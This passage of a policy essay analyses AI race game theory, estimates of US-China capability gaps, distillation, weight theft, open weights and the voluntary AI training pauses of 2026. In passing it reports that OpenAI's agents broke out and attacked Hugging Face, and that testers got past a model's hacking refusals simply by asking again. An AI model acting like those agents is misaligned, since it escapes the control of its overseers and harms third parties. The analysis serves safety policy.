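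Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is possible in a long race as long as C is larger than D. But D may well be larger, because better models bring in more revenue, and two companies that both race could each earn more before AGI arrives than two that both hold back. If C is 2, D is 4 and F is 5 in the example above, keeping the truce is worth 78 and breaking it is worth 88.5. In that case, a long race favours racing. A long race helps restraint only if holding back is also more profitable until AGI arrives, or if racing is dangerous long before then.

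### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that has no finish line and is dangerous while it is under way. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. A company's capability is all the progress it has made so far, so a year at full speed adds 1. The frontier is the leading company's capability.

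A safety threshold represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle. It rises by g a year, where g is between 0 and 1, so companies can develop faster than this or keep level with the threshold by developing at speed g. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a yearly risk, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard may be constant or may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard at once, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until the threshold reaches its level.

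A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

They compare a racing profile, in which both companies go at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing profile, in which a company's speed depends on its position. In the pacing profile, a follower races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then slows down and lets the follower draw level. When the companies are level, they race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are already a little above it, they pause until safety catches up.

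Suppose that g is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two companies that race together increase their profits at a rate of α − β, or 0.2 a year. Two that pace together do so at half that rate, 0.1 a year. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth, and a hazard of 0.1 a year (roughly a 10% annual chance of disaster) cancels the gain. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

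hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

This comparison of two joint outcomes does not show that either company would stick to pacing, since both sides also prefer mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. However, Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing becomes an equilibrium at exactly the same point. Suppose both companies pace until one speeds up, and then both race. Each sees the other's speed immediately, so the one that speeds up first gains no lead and gets only the payoff from joint racing. It has no reason to speed up unless both companies do better by racing than by pacing.

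Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher hazard. If a company is level with a rival that is certain to race, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival advances the frontier anyway. Only a company in the lead can reduce the danger, by holding the frontier at the threshold until the follower catches up. Doing so lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year, so it prefers to race if the hazard is below 0.25.

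| Hazard in the example | General condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 a year | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 a year | Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 a year | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain lasting pacing. Whatever its rival does, a company that starts level with it at the threshold can get at least the joint racing payoff by racing, and that payoff is worth more than pacing. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive.

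Whether companies pace can also depend on how far capability is ahead of safety when they start. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. Pacing from the threshold is then worth 5 times current annual profit, and racing is worth 4. But if the companies start above the threshold, they have to wait for safety to catch up, forgoing growth while the danger continues. By the paper's formulas, they will wait for up to about a year. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, the pacing profile itself has them race, even though they would have paced from the threshold.

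### What a rival's speed reveals

Between the two cutoffs, the result of a slowdown depends on what each company expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is exactly on the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The leader drops to the pacing speed while the follower continues at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower slows when it draws level, and both companies stay safe from then on. In the racing equilibrium, the follower never slows, so the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and then has to race again. Slowing down in this case earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

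The leader loses only about 1.5% from the failed attempt in that example, although the loss depends on the numbers chosen and would be larger with a longer lead. More important for judging real slowdowns, the follower behaves identically in both cases until it catches up, so a rival that keeps advancing after the leader slows down has not necessarily rejected restraint. But the leader can find out which game it is in only by giving up its lead, which is a lot to ask of a company or government that regards that lead as its protection.

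### Faster safety research

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by keeping level with a threshold that rises quickly. If the hazard is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the first cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04 and the second from 0.25 to 0.1, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

This does not hold if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold. When safety advances at 99% of full speed, a company that races gets only 0.01 further above the threshold each year. It gains little on a company that paces, but it also runs little risk for a long time. Both the gain and the risk shrink as safety speeds up, so racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety progresses. With the numbers above, racing remains an equilibrium if each unit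 of distance (a year's work at full speed) adds less than 0.05 to the yearly hazard.

Nobody knows which pattern fits AI. A constant hazard suits a danger that appears suddenly once systems pass a certain level of ability, and a growing hazard suits a danger that builds up. In either case, safety research that raises the threshold favours pacing, while research that only makes it less deadly to go beyond the threshold lowers the hazard and so favours racing, much as a less harmful accident did in RAND's one-shot game.

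### Hidden models

In the model so far, each company sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies use their newest AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, a new capability is invisible to the rival, brings in no profit and creates no danger.

A company that secretly breaks the truce can now race throughout the lag before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − g) × lag. The rival can then race too, but both have the same top speed, so it never catches up. The race still hurts the company that cheated, but no longer deprives it of a prize.

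Between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. The next table applies the paper's formula to the example, again with a discount rate of 0.3.

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 22 months |
| 0.20 | About 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing. These lags seem long compared with the time companies actually keep models to themselves, but two of the assumptions behind them are optimistic. One is that internal models are harmless, which the breakout by OpenAI's agents calls into question. The other is that both companies have the same fixed top speed. If a hidden model helps its developer build the next one faster, the lead keeps growing, and the rival needs to discover the hidden model much sooner.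 Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators, such as staff of the non-profit METR, inside companies, because a rival that learns about internal models early can respond before the lead is large.

However, earlier detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a simpler game in which a company that stops can never start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each company suspects that the other may be of a kind that never stops, and it learns of a stop only after a random delay. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

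Such a race can end in two ways. One company can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. This is more attractive when news travels fast, because the first to stop spends less time falling behind. Alternatively, both can stop on an agreed date. Fast news undermines this plan, because each company loses little by carrying on briefly to check that the other has stopped, and so is tempted to do it.

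In one of the paper's examples, the technology is extremely dangerous (a hazard of 1 a year) and each company sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, an agreed stop and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A company benefits from stopping first only if news takes less than about 7 months. The numbers are artificial, but the reasoning is relevant to agreements in which everyone stops on the same day. Slightly better monitoring could weaken such an agreement unless the monitoring is good enough for companies to risk stopping first.

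### Short races and long ones

In RAND's multi-round model, threats become ineffective when AGI is near. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone calculates an equilibrium. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a large population copy strategies that have done well. Some players always take safety precautions and some never do. Others, who are conditionally safe, take precautions in the first round and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

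Players in the model must complete a certain number of development steps to win a large prize. A player that skips precautions moves s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is close, everyone would be better off with precautions when the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but precautions spread through the population only when it is above 1 − 1/(3s). If reckless players are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, recklessness spreads although it makes everyone worse off. At a disaster risk of 75%, about 81% of the population ended up reckless in the simulations.

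Conditional safety does not help in a short race, because a player that takes precautions for even one round loses the prize to a reckless opponent. When the prize is a million steps away, the small gains at each step matter more and players have time to respond to one another. At the same disaster risk of 75%, the reckless share fell to between 13% and 20%. The conditional strategy did best when unsafe work was hard to discover, since it stops opponents from exploiting a player after the first round.

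Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that AGI is imminent could make a race less safe. This concern has some relevance now that companies describe rapid, predictable progress. A main reason to want restraint is the belief that powerful AI is close, but in these models that belief also contributes to the failure of restraint.

Falling behind in a race may matter as much as the race's length. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title states its main finding, uses a related game. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while a player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent can expect 121.6 if no disaster happens. If players have only these two strategies, the sole equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the disaster risk is below 51.5%, and for both to be safe when it is above 92.1%. Between those levels,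 both outcomes are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh's companies face the same three situations, which suggests that the wide middle range, where expectations decide the outcome, does not depend on the details of their model.

Repeated play does not always favour restraint either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which each can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse each time. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

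This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who argue that repetition makes restraint possible. A likely reason is that a grim trigger works only if the injured side can still retaliate. If one breakthrough or one strike can disable a rival, waiting is too risky for that rival. In both RAND papers, cooperation nevertheless depends on a danger that the two countries share.

### A pact between leader and laggard

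A leader can also offer its rival something in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. The lagging state gives up its own research. In return, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race.

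If only the leader experiments, it is sure to be the first to build "transformative AI", the breakthrough at the end of the race. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both states face fewer accidents than if both were experimenting.

Paying a rival to hold back would often work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays the laggard to stand still, its lead grows until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it never makes the first payment. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

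Whether the states can strike a deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is three or more discoveries ahead prefers not to share because it will probably win anyway. Both prefer a deal only when the gap is two discoveries. Higher stakes can make a deal more likely. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing the race here from 4 to 1, the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share, whatever the gap.

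The pact can survive some secrecy. A laggard could do research secretly, but it could not use the results openly, and an accident would expose the research. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the breakthrough is far off or if accidents are likely and costly. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may end even if the leader is honest, because a run of bad luck can leave it with nothing to share.

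Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that banned them from having any and gave them nothing in exchange. The final text obliged members to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. The evidence on whether the sharing itself helped is mixed. Some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

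A similar pact for AI would be harder to strike. A leader has less to offer when anyone can download capable models, and the knowledge that makes an AI system useful is largely the same knowledge that makes it powerful. AI also earns a great deal before any breakthrough, and in the model, sufficiently high earnings make a deal impossible whatever the gap between leader and laggard. Anthropic's proposal to extend the American lead would work against such a pact, since a leader that feels safe has less reason to share. Even a successful pact would prevent only the laggard's accidents, because the leader would remain free to continue towards the breakthrough.

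### More rivals, an unknown threshold and other motives

Most of these models have two players, but one result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more. If every company sees every stop immediately, each can stop at the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit, knowing that the others will follow one after another until the last one left prefers to stop as well. A single company that misses the news or does not reason this way breaks the sequence. Han and colleagues find that recklessness spreads over a wider range of risks when more teams compete, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless member. Under a grim trigger, if one of a dozen developers cheats, the others can punish it only by starting a race that also harms those who kept their word.

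*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes a bigger simplification in assuming that both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is. No one can measure it for real systems, and developers disagree about how much capability is safe. A company that sincerely places the threshold higher than its rival does will keep developing when the rival thinks both should slow down. This looks like cheating to the rival, and under a grim trigger it would end the truce for good. A workable agreement would need either a shared test of what is safe or a milder punishment than a permanent race.

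In the model, the threshold also rises at the same speed, g, whatever the companies do. In reality, the companies employ many of the people who work on safety. A race may draw those people away from safety work and lower g, while a long pause may deprive them of the advanced AI models they need to study. If safety research slows when capability research does, a pause helps less than it does in the model.

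Finally, the companies care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to everyone else. Excessive risk can also arise without competition. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a company whose rival never advances keeps going until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain.

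Governments may care most about staying ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that corresponds to a β close to α, where a rival's progress hurts almost as much as one's own progress helps. If β rises from 0.3 to 0.45 in the example, joint racing brings hardly any growth, and the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Racing still stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.25. Intense rivals therefore gain more from mutual restraint than mild ones do, but they can get stuck in a race just as easily.

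## How rivals keep advancing when one developer slows down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower advances through its own research, so its top speed stays the same when the leader slows down. Real followers also read the leader's papers, train on its models' answers and hire its staff. A follower that is six months behind and does all its own research at the leader's old speed would catch up six months after the leader stops, then pull ahead. A follower that can only copy might catch up but would never get ahead. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on how much real followers rely on the leader's work and on the size of the initial lead.

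### How long the leads are

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe that in advance, so most researchers instead work out how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. NIST used tests from five fields for its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking ability. It compares closed models, whose weights stay private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

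Other estimates are less precise. Bloomberg Intelligence compares performance in percentages, and its latest figure appears in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) each give an overall judgement.

| Period or date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
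|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | US and Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | NIST | Leading US models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Closed and open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | US and Chinese models | About 3% |
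| November 2026 | Freedom Frequency | US and Chinese developers | 6 to 9 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | US and Chinese models | Could reach 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because of their methods. The four-month average for open-weight models corresponds to a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Percentages are even harder to convert into time, because two models' scores converge as both approach the maximum. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's figure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. The figure fell to 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, but the estimates in months show no similar drop.

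A single release can also make a lead appear to shrink for a few weeks. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might be gone. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. By mid-September, K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

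Comparisons of US and Chinese models by release date miss models that companies have built but not released. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, first put the gap at under two months, because a Chinese model from April matched an American one from February. But Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February, and counting that raised the estimate to about six months.

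Past data are also little help in predicting how quickly a follower will match a sudden jump. Mythos Preview made such a jump in hacking in April, and AISI warned that its own results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Anthropic then tested both models on a set of software flaws, in results quoted by Willison (2026). GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while slightly older models never did. On this one narrow test, the follower came close to the leader in about four months.

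Leads between American companies are often shorter than the American lead over China. In Epoch AI's record, Google took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later, though the margins of error on the two scores overlap. A company that stopped for two months might therefore lose its place to American competitors while the country kept most of its lead over China.

### The rival's own research and published methods

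A slowdown doesn't stop a rival's own research, and Chinese companies clearly do a good deal of it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes laboratories that innovate close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of compute. They need less compute than national totals suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, but notes that even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. A country with much less compute can still train one competitive model, though it can't try as many ideas or run as many copies.

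Some of that research builds on work done elsewhere. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still needs more breakthroughs of its own, rather than improvements on existing approaches. If Tang is right, Chinese companies would keep advancing after an American slowdown but have fewer new directions to follow.

Rivals can learn from a leader even when it publishes little, because knowing that an approach works may save them months of trying others. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and kept most of the method to itself. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that R1 brought the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index to within about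 three points of the best American one.

There is therefore good evidence that ideas spread, but little evidence of how much of a follower's speed they explain. In *America First*, mtslive starts from one researcher's rough estimate of what lies behind Chinese progress and argues that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too. This seems right for discoveries the leader would otherwise have made and revealed, but followers could still use methods that are already public. The leader can also learn from its followers, since most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights.

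Safety work can spread to rivals in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that competitors will adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, but admits that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a standard technique when the stronger model's owner allows it. The dispute concerns developers that get the outputs by deception. SCSP describes a developer sending questions through a relay service that hides their origin, then training its own model on the answers.

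Anthropic says four Chinese companies made at least 44.8 million such exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It says operators linked to Alibaba made more than 28 million of them in about six weeks in spring 2026. Another company, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the counts. Even accurate counts would not show how much the copying helped. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate those advances from gains due to distillation.

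UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The Decoder thinks this fits an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. A model trained on another's answers learns little about subjects the other refuses to help with, and public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests. But this evidence is indirect and weak, because a company that had simply put less work into hacking would get the same result.

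A slowdown should weaken distillation more than any other channel, because followers have less to copy. This effect depends on the leader holding back new models from customers. If it slows its research but keeps releasing models it has already built, followers can keep learning from them. It also depends on other developers with equally good models holding theirs back, because a company that can move its traffic to a new Claude model in a day could probably move it to an OpenAI model about as fast.

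Anthropic expects China to catch up if the United States fails to stop distillation and chip leakage. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more a slowdown by all the American companies would slow China too. It is therefore hard to argue both that Chinese companies depend on copying and that they would carry on regardless of an American slowdown.

### Theft and the security of a lead

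Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, given enough chips. Stolen algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods of building and training models) take longer to exploit but help with every later model. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls a lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. Like Brundage, Parrack cites RAND research on how weak AI companies' security is against states, and adds that the companies would probably need help to improve it.

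This is fairly strong evidence of what a capable state could do. It is far less clear how often states have done it, because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

A slowdown doesn't in itself make a developer's existing weights any harder to steal. It may even make them a better target, because a model that stays the best for a year is worth more effort to steal than one that is replaced after three months. But a slowdown also gives the developer time to improve its security, which Parrack considers one of the main reasons to slow down. If the developer uses the time for something else, a rival may steal the weights and erase the lead that allowed it to slow down.

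### Open weights and the unilateralist's curse

When a developer releases a model's weights, every rival can build on that model. The evidence for this is very strong because the releases and their use are public. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, monitor users or ban them, and users can remove the model's safeguards, AISI explains. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Open-weight models also cost little to run. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Anthropic model that got equally far.

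That attack, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Four closed models had already completed it when UK AISI and CAISI gave it to Kimi K3, which finished it in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. But an ability that a few closed models already had is now available in a model that anybody can download. A leading developer cannot reverse this by slowing down, and doing so affects later open-weight releases only to the extent that their developers were learning from the leader.

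Whether a dangerous model becomes public therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to build one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and may be wrong. If they act separately on their own estimates, the member who most overestimates the benefit decides for everyone, so the group acts too often.

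Suppose ten developers can each build a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If one of the ten drops out, the chance is still 37%. With thirty developers it would be 79%.

If one of the ten is instead careless and has a 50% chance of releasing the model, the total risk is 68%. It falls only to 67% if a careful developer drops out, but to 37% if the careless one does. The developers most willing to restrain themselves are probably among the careful ones, so their restraint removes little of this risk.

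The example understates how much restraint helps. Developers share test results and read the same research, so their mistakes overlap and the true risk is lower than the formula gives. They also reach a capability at different times. Until others catch up, the leader alone decides whether to make it public, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of a group share their evidence before anyone acts, and that each ask why nobody else has acted yet. They also suggest deferring to the group, for example by a majority vote. These remedies suit people who share a goal but disagree about the facts, and do less to restrain a company that expects to profit from a release whatever the others think. The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse when any member can block a useful step, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

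### Staff and customers

Customers can switch quickly. China Daily reported that OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models side by side, processed about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the 30 days to early October, more than with any other model. V4.1 Flash was not the most capable model available. Price also matters, and Axios reported that Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one comparison of written answers and cost 40% less. A developer can therefore lose customers even when its models haven't fallen behind, and may still keep many customers after rivals overtake it.

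Lost revenue also leaves less money for chips and salaries. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American companies' income helps them attract Chinese researchers, who come for the pay, the compute and the colleagues. A long slowdown could send some of that talent to competitors. Staff and customers therefore differ from the other channels, because a slowdown may increase their flow to rivals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a developer's responsible practices can also influence its rivals. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Amodei is describing his own company's appeal, and his account is more about careful practices than slow development. He also thinks the effect is stronger when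 the company is in the lead, and a developer that slows down risks losing its lead.

Parrack's version of pacing would cap research but let companies keep selling their existing models, which would avoid much of the loss. Those sales would also let rivals keep improving through distillation, though only up to the level of the models on sale.

### Forethought's compute argument

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is about nine times as much compute rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI systems do more of the research, extra compute lets a developer run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

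Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of another does research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the difference in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The estimate is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87, so it fits a rule in which four times the compute gives twice the speed.

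The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5). If it used twice as much as the Chinese laboratory, or 57% of its own total, its research would be 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule. Its lead would grow by about five months a year, and it would have 43% of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

Compute also determines how many AI workers a country can run. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes a single American research effort. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

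Evidence from the past few years does not clearly support the argument. If an American laboratory did research 1.9 times as fast as its rivals and nothing leaked, its lead would grow by nearly 11 months a year. Yet recent estimates of the lead are close to the seven-month average since 2023, and AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. One explanation is that compute has only recently begun to speed up research in this way, which would fit Parrack's view that the effect grows as AI improves. Another is that followers make up the difference through the channels above. In that case, extra compute would make up for a slowdown only if less leaked to rivals.

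The argument also applies only to countries, not to single companies. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its closest competitors would be other American companies, and it has no 9 to 1 advantage over them.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies go on competing. If America has nine times as much compute as China, any company with more than a ninth of the American total would still have more than all of China. A company with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much, which by the square-root rule would make its research about 1.3 times as fast. Parrack says each leading American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. For the company with a fifth, that fraction would be 28%, which it could spare but which isn't small. Pooling would therefore shrink the American advantage without removing it,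 if the ratio really is 9 to 1.

Other estimates of the ratio are lower. Wang puts it at about 7 to 1. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted 14.3 million American AI chips against 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, or about 3 to 1, though the gap in computing power is wider because American chips are better. If the true ratio of computing power were 3 to 1, a company with a fifth of American compute would have 60% as much as China would if it pooled all its compute.

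The objection that export controls might fail is more serious, because the ratio depends on them. China cannot close the gap soon with its own chips. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. But 1% to 2% is far less than the ninth that Parrack credits to China, so much of China's compute probably comes from foreign chips. More sales or smuggling could raise its share quickly, whether or not American laboratories slowed down.

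The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that such a loss could be permanent because better AI builds better AI. But China has already recovered from a large gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. AI did much less of the research in those years, so the recovery is only a limited guide to whether a country that lost its lead now could catch up.

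Parrack proposes keeping American research spending above China's, for example at twice the level. If China still got ahead, its better AI would have to make its research more than 1.9 times as productive to cancel the compute advantage of an American laboratory that returned to full speed. That is a reasonable safety margin, but using it in time requires knowing how much China spends and how far it has progressed. Estimates of the American lead range from about four to nine months, so a government that gave up five months of a supposed nine-month lead could already be behind.

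## The voluntary slowdowns of 2026 and what they delayed

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, for about two weeks and then for eleven days. Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks. Both companies continued other research, so these were mild cases of one-sided restraint, but they still give some evidence of how much time such restraint gains and whether rivals follow.

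### OpenAI's two pauses

Outside groups had been urging the AI industry to slow down for years, and by the summer of 2026 pressure was also coming from inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the signatories were engineers and executives close to the frontier, whereas earlier open letters had come from outside critics. The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

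A few weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had unilaterally paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

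*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the pause covered the newest models intended for release. Some of the work had restarted by the time OpenAI announced the pause, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September.

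OpenAI also extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. If all its research were monitored this way, the same chips would do 83% as much research work. By the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates, research would then be about 9% slower, a loss of about a month a year. The real loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the research, but a lasting safety measure that uses computing power in this way could slow a company more than a two-week pause.

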